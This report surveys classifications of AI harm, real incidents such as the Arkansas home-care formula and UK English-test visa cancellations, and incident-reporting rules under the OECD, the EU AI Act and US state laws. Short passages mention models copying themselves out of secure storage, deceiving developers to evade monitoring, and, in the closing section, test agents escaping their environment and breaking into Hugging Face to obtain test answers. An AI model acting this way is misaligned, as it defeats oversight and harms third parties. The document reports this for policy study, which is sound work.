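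The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to rate incidents in 13 categories of harm. Ten are based on CSET's earlier categories, and the three additions are psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to what people know or can find out), and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

### Categories checked against ethical theory

Javed Khan and Sharmila Prithula, computer scientists at Kent State University, produced the list of more than 66 harms mentioned in the previous section. They call it HARM66+ and want it to help score ethical risks in AI and cybersecurity. It has three levels. The first separates harm to individual people from harm to everything else, including ecosystems, infrastructure, companies and political institutions. The second has eleven categories, six for individuals and five for the rest, and the third lists the specific harms.

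Khan and Prithula assembled the list from existing literature. They report that it covers every harm in the AIAAIC collection, and they also tested it on the plots of 16 science fiction works. They then removed each category in turn to see whether any harms could no longer be expressed without it.

In the most unusual check, Khan and Prithula compared the categories with eleven ethical theories, among them utilitarianism, which judges actions by their effects on well-being, and theories based on duties or rights. For each theory and category, they decided whether the theory condemns the harm directly, indirectly or only under certain conditions. On a scale where 3 means direct condemnation and 0 means neutrality, physical or medical harm averages 2.91 and financial or occupational harm 1.91. Their significance tests add little, because they compare each average with zero, and every category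 was bound to pass since no theory was rated neutral on any of them. The averages also depend on the researchers' own reading of the theories. The results show that people with different moral views could accept the categories, but not that the list is complete.

### How the lists overlap

Comparing the lists requires a rule for what counts as an omission. Abercrombie and colleagues compared their own scheme with eight others and marked CSET's as lacking psychological harm, although Hoffmann and Frase name it as an example of intangible harm. In the table below, "omitted" means that a scheme has no category or named subcategory for the group. The CSET entry also lists what the version of its scheme for the AI Incident Database leaves out.

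| Group of harm | Weidinger and colleagues | Shelby and colleagues | Hoffmann and Frase (CSET) | Abercrombie and colleagues | Slattery and colleagues | Khan and Prithula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily | Omitted, except as a result of bad advice | Under interpersonal | Own category | Own category | Omitted, except as a result of other risks | Own category |
| Psychological | Under hate speech | Under interpersonal and quality of service | Named, but omitted in the database version | Own category | Under toxic content and overreliance | Own category |
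| Economic | Under socioeconomic | Under allocative and societal | Own category | Own category | Under socioeconomic | Two categories |
| Rights and liberty | Only surveillance and censorship | Under interpersonal and societal | Own category | Own category, plus autonomy | Under misuse and human-computer interaction | Own category |
| Discrimination | Own area | Three of the five types | Own category | Under human rights and societal | Own domain | Under financial or occupational |
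| Privacy | Own area | Under interpersonal | Own category, but omitted in the database version | Under human rights | Own domain, with security | Under digital and reputational |
| Information and democracy | Own area, plus malicious uses | Under societal | Two categories | Under societal and political | Own domain, plus misuse | Under social, cultural and political |
| Environment | Under environmental and socioeconomic | Under societal | With property and infrastructure | Own category | Under socioeconomic and environmental | Own category |
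| Large-scale catastrophe | Omitted on purpose | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted as a group | Under misuse and system safety | Omitted as a group |

Of the six schemes, only the three that came from outside AI research have a main category for bodily injury. This is partly because Weidinger and colleagues dealt with programs that produce text, which rarely injures anyone directly, and Slattery and colleagues inherited their structure. In the Repository, a pedestrian's death would probably fall under "lack of capability or robustness", which describes the car's failure rather than the harm to the pedestrian.

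Discrimination, by contrast, accounts for three of Shelby's five types but is only one of more than 66 entries in HARM66+, where it comes under financial or occupational harm. A developer who used only HARM66+ could overlook discrimination in a system unrelated to money or work, such as a search engine that returns demeaning images.

### Where the borders are in dispute

Misinformation appears in all six schemes, but they don't make clear whether it is a harm or a cause of harm. Suppose a chatbot recommends a dangerously high dose of a medicine. If nobody reads the answer, nobody is worse off. A patient who reads it may form a false belief, and she may be injured if she takes the dose. Weidinger and colleagues list the spread of false information and the resulting material harm as separate risks within one area.

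Other classifications separate harms from their causes more sharply. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023) distinguishes text that can hurt people as soon as they read it, such as negative stereotypes, from text that does harm only if something else happens. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) classifies the failures of generative AI separately from the harms that follow. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) uses "risk source" for anything that can give rise to a risk, and places it before harm in the chain of causes. By that definition, the wrong dose is a risk source and the poisoning is the harm.

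This works well for a single false answer but less well for a whole society. Abercrombie and colleagues define "information degradation" to include loss of trust in accurate information. If thousands of people stop believing correct medical advice, they have lost something valuable even before anyone falls ill. It therefore makes sense to treat a false statement as a cause of harm, and a lasting loss of reliable knowledge as a harm.

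There is less agreement about loss of autonomy. Abercrombie and colleagues found it in only three of the eight schemes they compared with their own. Shelby and colleagues include, under loss of agency or control, the case of someone whose photo app showed them a picture of their dead mother during working hours and left them distracted for the rest of the day. Abercrombie and colleagues define loss of autonomy as losing the ability to make informed decisions or pursue goals, and one unwelcome photo would probably not meet that definition.

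The argument for counting loss of autonomy as a harm is that people can lose control over important parts of their lives without being injured. A claimant who cannot find out why a computer approved her benefits, or challenge it if it later stops them, has no say in a process she depends on. But every recommendation system influences what people choose, so a loose definition would make almost any use of one a harm. The stricter definition avoids this, though annotators would still have to judge when influence becomes a loss of ability, and Hoffmann and Frase's experience suggests that they would often disagree.

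Another dispute is whether harm to society is anything more than many harms to individuals. Abercrombie and colleagues list "personal health deterioration" and "damage to public health" as distinct harms, yet note that the second is likely when the first affects many people. Here the harm to society looks like the sum of harms to individuals, but harm to an election is different. If false messages about the date of a town's mayoral election keep 2,000 people at home and the winner's margin is 500, each of the 2,000 loses one vote, but everyone else in the town, including people who never saw the messages, also gets a mayor who might not have won otherwise.

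Shelby and colleagues describe societal harms as often indirect and not necessarily the result of any single incident. That makes them hard to record. The *AI Incident Tracker* rates one incident at a time, so its makers say it does not capture harms that build up across many events, such as the displacement of workers. In an earlier version of the tracker, the MIT AI Risk Repository reported that only one incident had caused more than negligible direct damage to the environment. This is weak evidence that AI does little environmental damage, because a data centre's daily use of electricity and water would not be reported as an incident. The same problem affects most pernicious harm, so a list of societal harms is useful only if someone also collects evidence other than incidents.

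Finally, people disagree about whether catastrophic risks belong in the same list as harms such as biased adverts and leaked addresses. Weidinger and colleagues excluded risks from superintelligence and from capabilities they expected to be several years away. They finished that work in the summer of 2021, and those years have now passed, so the exclusion no longer separates present risks from future ones. Abercrombie and colleagues also concentrated on near-term harms, which they believe have received too little attention, though their definition of "loss of life" includes extinction. Slattery and colleagues include weapons capable of mass harm and AI systems that seek power.

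A combined list ensures that a developer cannot forget either group. But "catastrophe" describes how bad a harm is, while "bodily" and "economic" describe what kind it is, so an engineered epidemic would be both a catastrophe and a bodily harm. The *AI Incident Tracker* separates severity from kind by giving every category five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. This works for a catastrophe that has happened, but one that has not happened can appear only in a list of risks. Abercrombie and colleagues partly allow for this by letting annotators mark a harm as potential, though only where reports about an incident suggest that it is reasonably likely.

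### One hiring tool under three schemes

An invented case shows how much the choice of list matters. An employer receives 400 applications, half from women, who are as well qualified as the men. Software trained on past hiring decisions picks 28 men and 12 women for interview. Equal treatment would have given about 20 of each, so roughly eight women missed an interview. If the employer hires one in four interviewees, about two of those women would have got a job.

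The software also transcribes recorded answers and makes more mistakes with some dialects. One applicant records her answers four times before the transcript makes sense. The employer never tells applicants how the software scored them.

A reviewer using Shelby and colleagues' scheme would class the missed interviews as allocative harm, specifically a loss of opportunity. The repeated recordings would be quality-of-service harm, and the applicants' inability to challenge their scores would be a loss of control, which is a type of interpersonal harm. If many employers bought the same software, the reviewer could add societal harm. This classification describes in detail which groups the tool treats worse and how, but it does not rate how serious each harm is, and it can miss victims outside those groups. For example, a man whom the software rejects because it misread a date on his CV loses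 the same chance of a job, but Shelby and colleagues define allocative harm in terms of historically marginalised groups.

Under CSET's framework, the interview figures support a finding of differential treatment, which is an intangible harm. Lost wages would be a tangible financial loss, but nobody can tell which two women would have been hired. The record might therefore show no tangible harm, although two people are without a salary because of the software. CSET's version for the AI Incident Database does not distinguish between actual and potential intangible harm, so the bias would get the same harm label if the employer had found it in a test and never used the software. The applicant's wasted time has no category, though Hoffmann and Frase allow organisations to add one.

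An auditor using the Repository's domains would record unfair discrimination, unequal performance across groups and a lack of transparency. Including transparency is useful because the secret scores then count as a problem in themselves, and one that makes errors harder to find and correct. But the auditor would have no obvious place to record one woman's lost salary. The subdomain on inequality and employment covers widespread uses of AI, such as automating jobs, and Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely or severe each risk is.

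The employer could fill in all three records correctly and still not know whether to replace the old hiring data, correct the transcription software or have a recruiter read the rejected applications.

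## What do recorded cases show about how AI harm comes about?

Dobbe calls the new harms of AI "both grave and pernicious" only in the abstract of his chapter, and he never defines either word. Five questions help to tell grave harm from pernicious harm: how badly does it affect one person, how quickly does it arrive, can the victim see what caused it, how many people does it reach, and can anyone undo it?

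Grave harm is severe. A man who spends a month in jail for someone else's crime knows from the first night that he is being harmed, and he can't get the month back. Pernicious harm builds up slowly, spreads widely and is hard to notice and trace. If software makes doctors slightly more reluctant to prescribe painkillers, each patient may blame her own doctor, and nobody sees the total effect. Such harm is often easy to reverse early on, when few people have noticed it, and much harder once it has built up. A harm can be both grave and pernicious, as in the Dutch benefits scandal, where false accusations affected many families and cost some of them their homes.

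### Six routes to harm

In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) looked for recurring patterns in how harm arises. She co-developed CSET's four-part test for AI harm, and she again used the AI Incident Database, a non-profit project that has collected cases of harm and near misses since November 2020. By October 2025 it held more than 1,200 incidents, 279 of them added that year.

Hoffmann first traced the "chain of harm", meaning the events between the deployment of the AI system and the damage, in more than 200 incidents that CSET had already annotated. She found six recurring mechanisms. Because those incidents had not been chosen at random, she then checked whether the mechanisms also fitted a random sample of 200 incidents from the database.

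Three of the mechanisms involve someone who means to do harm. In harm by design, the developer builds a system for a harmful purpose, as with apps that turn ordinary photographs of women into fake nudes. In misuse, only the user has the harmful purpose. In 2023, for example, users of the forum 4chan used a commercial voice generator to produce hateful messages in the voices of celebrities. The third mechanism is an attack on the AI system itself. The attacker may want to extract private data, corrupt the system's behaviour or stop it working. Most attacks in the database are researchers' experiments that hurt nobody. The rest are often attempts to get round a chatbot's safeguards, which is a step towards misuse.

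The other three mechanisms don't require such intent. An AI failure is an error, a malfunction or a biased output. Hoffmann's best-known example is COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. A failure of human oversight occurs when the person who should catch an error doesn't. For instance, drivers of partly automated cars stop watching the road, and American investigators found many crashes in which the car had returned control to the driver less than a second before impact. Integration harm comes from a system that works as intended in a setting that doesn't suit it. Starbucks used software to match its employees' shifts to the expected number of customers, which left them with schedules that changed at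 short notice and hours that varied widely from week to week.

In the random sample, AI failures contributed to 89 of the 200 incidents. In 48, Hoffmann could narrow the mechanism to harm by design or misuse but couldn't tell which, because outsiders rarely know what model someone used or who built it. The counts overlap because an incident can have several mechanisms.

Hoffmann concludes that most incidents are unintentional. This result depends partly on her rule of treating harm as unintended unless there was evidence to the contrary. Damage that a company could easily have foreseen but recklessly ignored would therefore usually count as integration harm. The second stage shows that the six categories can accommodate the incidents in the database, but the study reports no second coder, so it doesn't show that another person would sort them the same way. Two of her main examples look different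 in more detailed sources.

### Home care in Arkansas

Arkansas pays for carers to visit elderly and disabled people at home, so they don't have to move into an institution. Nurses used to decide how many hours of help each person needed. In January 2016 the state began using a formula to decide instead, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court ordered information*. The programme had about 8,000 recipients (Associated Press, 2018).

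*What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (Lecher, 2018) describes how a formula set the number of hours of care people received. An assessor asked a long list of questions and typed the answers into a computer. The software scored about 60 of them and used a kind of flowchart to place each person in a category with a set number of hours. For some people, scoring three instead of four on a single item meant losing dozens of hours a month. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, had been getting 56 hours a week. The formula reduced this to 32, although her condition hadn't changed.

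Hoffmann classes this as an AI failure and reports that errors in handling conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy led to wrong calculations for more than 19 per cent of beneficiaries. Lecher describes two separate problems. The software vendor had installed a version of the formula that ignored diabetes, and the figure of about 19 per cent, which would be roughly 1,500 of 8,000 people, refers only to this omission. The figure comes from Brant Fries, a University of Michigan professor and president of interRAI, the non-profit group that designed the formula. Fries denied that leaving out diabetes was an error, and New York used the same version. The vendor did admit to a coding mistake involving cerebral palsy, which produced wrong results for hundreds of people and mostly gave them too few hours.

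Neither the state nor the vendor found these problems by checking the software. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas, sued the state, and in court he asked Fries to work out which category one of his clients belonged in. Fries went through the client's answers, and after a break the state's lawyer admitted that the computer had been using the wrong calculation. At one point, 196 people had appealed through the ordinary process and only nine had won, mostly on procedural grounds. A claimant can hardly appeal against a coding mistake that the agency itself doesn't know about. Yet when officials learned of the cerebral palsy mistake, some suggested in emails that people who hadn't appealed had given up their right to contest the cuts.

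Correcting the code would have restored only some of the lost hours. The formula determines how much care one category gets relative to another, but the state decides how many hours to put into the formula. De Liban says in Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) that the state had not projected how large the cuts would be. Officials defended the formula as more objective than the nurses, whose decisions they thought were open to favouritism, and said that many people had gained hours. According to the recipients, the state couldn't produce figures for either the gains or the losses.

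The judge stopped the formula in May 2018 because the state had not given the public adequate notice of the change. His ruling did not depend on the formula's accuracy. Arkansas moved to another system in 2019. De Liban estimated in The Markup's *Can a Robot Decide My Medical Treatment?* (2020) that the new assessment removed about 30 per cent of previously eligible people from the programme. "AI failure" is therefore an incomplete diagnosis. It covers the coding mistake, but an error-free formula could still have cut Dobbs's hours if the state had set the totals low enough.

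### English tests in Britain

Most foreign students need to pass an English test to get a British visa. In February 2014 a BBC documentary uncovered organised cheating at two test centres, where fluent speakers took the speaking test in place of the candidates. Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organisation responsible for the test, then used voice recognition software to look for the same voice on several candidates' recordings. The government cancelled visas based on the results.

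Hoffmann uses this case to illustrate failed oversight. In her account, the software flagged 97 per cent of the recordings, and human reviewers confirmed more than half of them without being alarmed by such an implausible figure. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019) gives a different account, in which the software flagged 88 per cent of the 66,471 tests taken worldwide. Two trained listeners then checked each flagged recording. They agreed with the software in 58 per cent of cases and had at least some doubt about the rest. The 97 per cent figure comes from the final results for the 58,458 tests taken in the UK, after the listeners' review and other checks. ETS declared 33,663 of these "invalid" and 22,476 "questionable", and cleared 2,222.

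The listeners were therefore more sceptical than Hoffmann suggests, but their doubts rarely cleared anyone. According to the BBC's later investigation, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, ETS could call a test questionable simply because the candidate had taken it at a centre with many invalid results. An honest candidate at such a centre could remain under suspicion even if the voice on her recording was her own.

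Hoffmann thinks automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, probably influenced the reviewers. According to the National Audit Office's summary, an expert for the National Union of Students said that the software could be wrong in up to 20 per cent of cases and human listeners in up to 30 per cent. To estimate how much automation bias matters, suppose these are the rates at which each wrongly accuses an honest candidate. If the two listeners judge independently of the software and each other, all three will be wrong together in 1.8 per cent of cases (0.2 × 0.3 × 0.3). If the listeners always follow the software, the rate is 20 per cent. An expert for the government put the error rate at well below 1 per cent, or up to about 350 cases, but had to make assumptions about how well the software and the listeners had performed. Neither expert's estimate shows whether a particular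 student cheated.

The government lacked the expertise to check the results and didn't ask for an expert opinion before it began cancelling visas. ETS was under criminal investigation while it supplied the evidence, as the APPG on TOEIC, a group of British parliamentarians, pointed out. By March 2019 at least 11,356 people who had taken the test had left the country, 2,468 of them by force. About 12,500 people had appealed, and some 3,700 had won. The number of successful appeals doesn't show how many people were falsely accused, because some people won on human rights grounds and the government didn't record the reasons. Cheating was widespread, but about 100 people with "invalid" speaking tests had scored below the level required for study in the UK, which is odd if they had hired good English speakers to take the test for them.

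The AI Incident Database's *Incident 162* covers all this with one news article, published eight years after the events began. An automated classifier has classified the incident as "lack of capability or robustness" and named AI as the main cause, whereas Hoffmann blames human oversight. The audit office's findings point to a third explanation, that a government department acted on evidence it couldn't assess. Combining such labels is difficult, as *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026) acknowledges about its own incident data, where each incident gets only one risk domain even if it spans several.

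### Opioid scores and face matches

NarxCare gives American doctors and pharmacists a score for each patient's risk of misusing opioids or overdosing on them. The company behind it stresses that the score should inform decisions, not determine them. Hoffmann explains that doctors find the score hard to disregard because many states require them to consult the program before they prescribe controlled drugs, and in some states the police can look at the data without a warrant. Doctors who fear losing their licence therefore prescribe less, even to people who need the drugs. Patients with chronic pain or several serious illnesses have had trouble getting their medication and have suffered more pain as a result.

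Hoffmann relies here on a 2021 *Wired* article and gives no figure for the number of patients affected. Such a figure would be hard to produce, because a doctor worried about prosecution might have refused the same prescription without the score, and a patient who leaves without painkillers may never learn that a score existed. A fair assessment would also have to count any overdoses that the tool prevented.

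The database also includes wrongful arrests made after facial recognition software matched a suspect's photograph to the wrong person. Hoffmann counts at least eleven incidents, but the entries she lists appear to cover only nine events, one of them an attempted arrest. Three entries share a date in November 2022 and seem to describe the same Georgia man, whom Louisiana police had wrongly identified. According to the entry titles, one case involved a $200,000 settlement, one person was reportedly sexually assaulted in jail, and another spent four years in jail.

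Hoffmann treats these arrests as AI failures, but they could equally be failures of oversight, because the software only suggests a name and a police officer decides whether to arrest. In one case, the police arrested a man for stealing socks although he had an alibi.

| Case | Effect on victims | Visibility of the cause | How it came to light | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas home care | Less help with eating, washing and getting to bed | People saw the cut but not the formula or its mistakes | A lawsuit | Both |
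| English tests | Cancelled visas, interrupted studies, removal from the country | Students knew the accusation but couldn't get the original recordings | Appeals, experts, auditors and journalists | Both |
| NarxCare | More pain and a lower quality of life | Patients may never learn of the score | A magazine article | Mainly pernicious |
| Face recognition arrests | Jail, in one case for four years | The victim knows at once that the arrest is wrong, though perhaps not that software prompted it | Probably criminal and civil proceedings | Grave |

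Restoring hours or granting leave to stay could formally reverse the Arkansas cuts and the visa cancellations, but could not give people back the care they had missed or the years of study they had lost. In both cases the people running the system learned of its problems from outsiders.

### Do more capable models do more harm?

Hoffmann concludes from her cases that the risk of harm to date "correlates only weakly with model capabilities", and that rules covering only the most powerful models will therefore miss much of the danger. Arkansas's formula supports her conclusion, since it is simple enough to fit on about 20 printed pages.

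Her examples refute the idea that only advanced AI is dangerous, but she doesn't calculate a correlation or measure how capable the systems in her sample are. Counting incidents wouldn't be enough either. Simple scoring tools have been used for years to make decisions about large numbers of people, so they could produce many incidents even if each use were fairly safe. A proper test would compare harm per use, or per person affected, between weaker and stronger systems.

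Simple tools were still causing trouble in 2026, as a dispute in Nebraska shows. In July 2025 the state adopted another interRAI assessment, this time to set funding for people with developmental disabilities. The Nebraska Department of Health and Human Services' *Implementation and Use of Assessment Tools for Developmental Disability Waiver Participants Report* (2026) covers the first 4,570 people reassessed. Of these, 24 per cent moved up at least one funding tier and 17 per cent moved down, compared with about 10 per cent of reassessments that led to a reduction under the previous tool. The department says families used to request reassessment mainly when needs had grown, so the old figures missed people whose needs had fallen. It adds that a supervisor now reviews every reduction.

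*Mental health professionals highlight errors in Nebraska assessment for developmentally disabled* (Bamer, 2026) reports that two professionals who are also parents of participants told a state committee in September that they had found seven errors in the calculations, including figures that officials had mistyped when copying interRAI's table. In one of their examples, one participant would get nearly $68,000 too much and another would lose the same amount. Legal Aid of Nebraska has sued over the cuts, according to the National Health Law Program's *Nebraskan with Disabilities, Backed by Four Nonprofits, Sues State*. The state has promised to look into the alleged errors but refuses to pause reductions while it waits for an outside review, which it expects in spring 2027. Until then, it is unclear how many of the 785 people who moved down were wrongly assessed. A typing error in a table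 can have such effects only because the state has tied people's funding to the result, and that has little to do with how capable the software is.

Hoffmann's claim is less convincing for intentional harm. She herself notes that general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform many kinds of task, appears more often than specialised software in the database's cases of malicious misuse. Her examples include state-backed hackers using ChatGPT to write deceptive messages and criminals using it to create malicious software. A model that wrote bad code would have been of little use to those criminals. But fake nudes spread without any new capability. Image generators had existed since about 2017, and incidents surged only when easy-to-use apps became widely available.

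When a chatbot gives a wrong answer, somebody usually has to act on it before any damage occurs. An agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, can make a payment or delete a file directly. The harm it can do depends on its permissions, much as the Arkansas formula's effects depended on the authority the state gave it. It probably also depends on the agent's capability, because an agent that gets stuck halfway through a task does less, including less damage. Hoffmann's study, published in October 2025, describes no case of a language model causing harm while working through a long task alone, so her finding about past incidents shouldn't be extended to the agents of 2026.

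### What incident records miss

Hoffmann warns that the AI Incident Database contains too many cases that are attention-grabbing or linked to current debates, because it relies on news reports. She suspects that it understates integration harm, which is rarely spectacular, relative to the misuse of generative AI. Her figure of 89 AI failures in 200 incidents is therefore an estimate of the share among recorded incidents. The share among all harms could be much higher or lower.

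The number of entries is also a poor guide to the number of victims. COMPAS has one entry, although ProPublica's analysis covered more than 18,000 people with risk scores. A single arrest in Louisiana seems to account for three entries. Tammy Dobbs appears both in the entry on home care in Arkansas and in another that covers similar systems in five states and Washington, DC. A rise in the total may therefore reflect more harm, more reporting or a different way of dividing events into entries.

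Many victims never reach a journalist, because they first have to notice the harm, suspect a computer and find someone who can check. Idaho built its own home-care formula around 2011, and some people's funds fell by as much as 42 per cent. Lecher recounts that the state refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. Only a lawsuit revealed that the state had discarded most of its data as too flawed and built the formula on the rest. In Nebraska, the parents who reported errors had professional training in mental health, which most families lack. The people least able to investigate a decision may be the most dependent on the service, so the records probably miss the worst-affected groups more often than others.

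Gradual harms are missing too, because there is no single event to report. Hoffmann's examples include data centres' use of electricity, students who learn less because they rely on AI, and AI companions that damage people's relationships with one another. She calls for compulsory incident reporting, which would supply better details about the systems involved but would do little to record gradual harms, since a company can't report an event that nobody has recognised.

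Other methods can find such harm. In 2016 the Chicago police began using ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire and alerts officers. A 2024 evaluation, which Hoffmann cites, found that over the next six years the alerts led to about 70 dispatches a day. Officers arrived later at emergency calls from the public and were less likely to make an arrest. The evaluators could detect this because they compared response times across the whole city, while a caller who waited a few minutes longer would have had no reason to suspect a gunshot detector.

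## Which AI harms must be reported, and who decides?

The AI Incident Database relies on news reports, so it can miss any harm that a company does not disclose. Some governments now require AI companies to report incidents. These rules need to define a reportable incident, and a word like "serious" in the definition can determine whether a company must contact a regulator within two days or not at all. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that in July 2025 only China and the European Union (EU) had adopted reporting duties for general-purpose AI. California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws.

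### The OECD's definitions

The OECD wanted governments to have common terms that each could adapt. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, drew on a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws. They start from the difference between actual and potential harm. An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm in one of four groups:

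- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to any of these harms. Each term has a "serious" version with a higher threshold, such as a death or an irreversible disruption of infrastructure. The most severe category is the AI disaster, a serious incident that disrupts a whole community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope.

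Suppose the warning system for premature babies gives a sick infant a low score, but a nurse notices the child's colour and orders tests in time. On the OECD's scale, this is a serious AI hazard because the infant could have died. If the infant dies, it is a serious AI incident. Leveson, however, reserves the word "incident" for near misses like the first case. If a hospital used her terms and a ministry used the OECD's, their counts of "incidents" might not include any of the same events.

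Perset and Aranda interpret the four groups broadly. Psychological harm counts as harm to health, and financial loss counts as harm to property. Hate speech, misinformation and damage to a person's reputation fall in the rights group. They also note that many small incidents can add up to a serious one, so the groups could also cover pernicious harm.

The broad definitions don't burden governments, because they don't require anyone to report. Each jurisdiction decides which incidents and hazards to address and what "serious" means. The definitions were meant as the basis for a common reporting framework, which followed in 2025. Perset and Aranda expected the framework to cover further properties of a harm, such as severity, geographic scale and reversibility.

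### The EU's "serious incident"

The EU's AI Act turns similar words into a legal duty. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
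- serious harm to property or the environment

The Act's definition resembles the OECD's list because Perset and Aranda worked partly from a draft of the Act. But the definition covers only harm that has happened, so it has no equivalent of the OECD's "hazard".

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains how companies should apply the definition to high-risk systems, the Act's term for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring. The definition uses the word "serious" for outcomes affecting health, infrastructure and property, but not for breaches of rights. On a literal reading, a provider would have to report any breach of rights, even one that affected a single person. The Commission rejects that reading and would require reports only of breaches that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale". It argues that authorities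 would otherwise receive many reports that require no action. Its examples of reportable breaches include a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender.

Under this interpretation, the Dutch authorities' use of a second nationality as a sign of fraud would probably have been reportable, because it affected so many families. The mother in the earlier example, who lost her benefits because of an outdated income record, would fall below the threshold even if the office had breached her rights. However, large-scale discrimination usually comes to light one complaint at a time. A provider has 15 days to report a serious incident after becoming aware of it, but a provider that never compares how its software treats different groups may never become aware of the discrimination.

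The European Commission counts psychological harm as serious harm to health only in severe cases. A psychological disease qualifies if it impairs significant life activities, including day-to-day functioning. Months of anxiety over a false accusation of fraud might not qualify, though they would be harm to health under the OECD's definition.

It is less clear whether financial harm must be reported. The draft's test for property damage is mainly whether the property can still serve its purpose, and the damage should also exceed 5 per cent of the purchase price. That test is easier to apply to a crushed car than to a lost salary. But under the draft, companies should also consider the effect on people's livelihoods, so a provider could argue for or against reporting the case of a family that lost its benefits.

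The causation rules cover indirect harm, so a wrong analysis of a scan counts if it leads a doctor to choose a harmful treatment. But the draft excludes harm that results from wrong and unexpected use or from unexpected errors by users. If a caseworker misread a fraud score, the provider could argue that the resulting harm need not be reported. Dobbe's wider boundary would include the caseworker's training and instructions, and therefore the reason for the mistake.

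Other regulators handle some harms. The Act's reporting rules do not cover AI built into cars and aircraft, because those products have their own safety laws, so a crash like the one in Tempe would not be reportable. For medical devices, the Act requires reports only of rights breaches. If the warning system for infants is legally a medical device, its provider would report a missed infection under medical device law and discrimination between groups of infants under the AI Act. Finding out how often AI harms patients would therefore require combining at least two sets of records. All these details come from draft guidance issued for consultation, and the final version may set different thresholds.

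### The duties in force in Europe

None of this helps a rejected job applicant yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 and, for some systems, to 2 August 2028.

The duty that applies now covers general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Since August 2025, their providers have had to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The Commission's guidelines for these providers (European Commission, 2025) apply the same four outcomes and add serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and cases in which a model copies itself out of secure storage. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15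 million, whichever is higher.

A voluntary code of practice sets out how providers can comply. The first report is due within 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the type of harm, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists what the report must describe: the chain of events, the people affected, the model's involvement and the root cause. Updates follow every four weeks, and a final report is due within 60 days of the company resolving the incident. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) also defines a "near miss" as a serious incident that could have occurred but did not, although the legal duty to report applies to serious incidents.

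These rules have arrived in an odd order, given the recorded cases. Many of the people harmed so far were harmed by simple scoring tools, whose providers have at least another year before they must report anything under the Act.

### California, New York and Illinois

American law has a similar bias towards advanced models. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that no federal law clearly requires companies to report when an AI agent breaks out of its test environment. At the state level, California's SB 53 is in force, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the beginning of 2027. All three apply to developers of "frontier" models, the most advanced general-purpose ones, so none would have covered the formula that cut home care in Arkansas.

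According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), the three laws use the same definition of a "critical safety incident". It has four categories, three of which require actual harm. Among these three, the lowest threshold is bodily injury, and the highest is death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. An accident that seriously injured 40 people and did $900 million in damage would fall below the highest threshold, though it might qualify under a category that requires only bodily injury. The definition has no category for discrimination or psychological harm.

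The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if no injury results. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased.

The deadlines differ even though the definition is the same. California gives developers 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours. Arnold and Llerena complain that existing laws require little more than a date and a brief summary, far less than the European code calls for.

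In the table, "EU, high-risk" follows the Commission's draft guidance.

| | OECD | EU, high-risk | EU, general-purpose | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | None | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Since August 2025 | California now, the others from 2027 |
| Who reports | Nobody is obliged to | Mainly the provider | Providers of the most capable models | Frontier developers |
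| Death of one person | Serious incident | Yes, within 10 days | Yes | Only within the listed categories |
| Psychological harm | Yes, as harm to health | Only a serious disease | Only if it is serious harm to health | No category |
| Discrimination | Yes, as a violation of rights | Only on a large scale | Yes, if it breaches EU law on fundamental rights | No category |
| Loss of income | Yes, as harm to property | Unclear | Unclear | No category of its own |
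| Near misses | Yes, as hazards | No | No, though a cybersecurity breach may count without further harm | Only the deception category |

### An incident at the edge of the definitions

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the test answers. Nobody died or was injured, and no critical infrastructure failed, but most people would still expect a regulator to hear about it.

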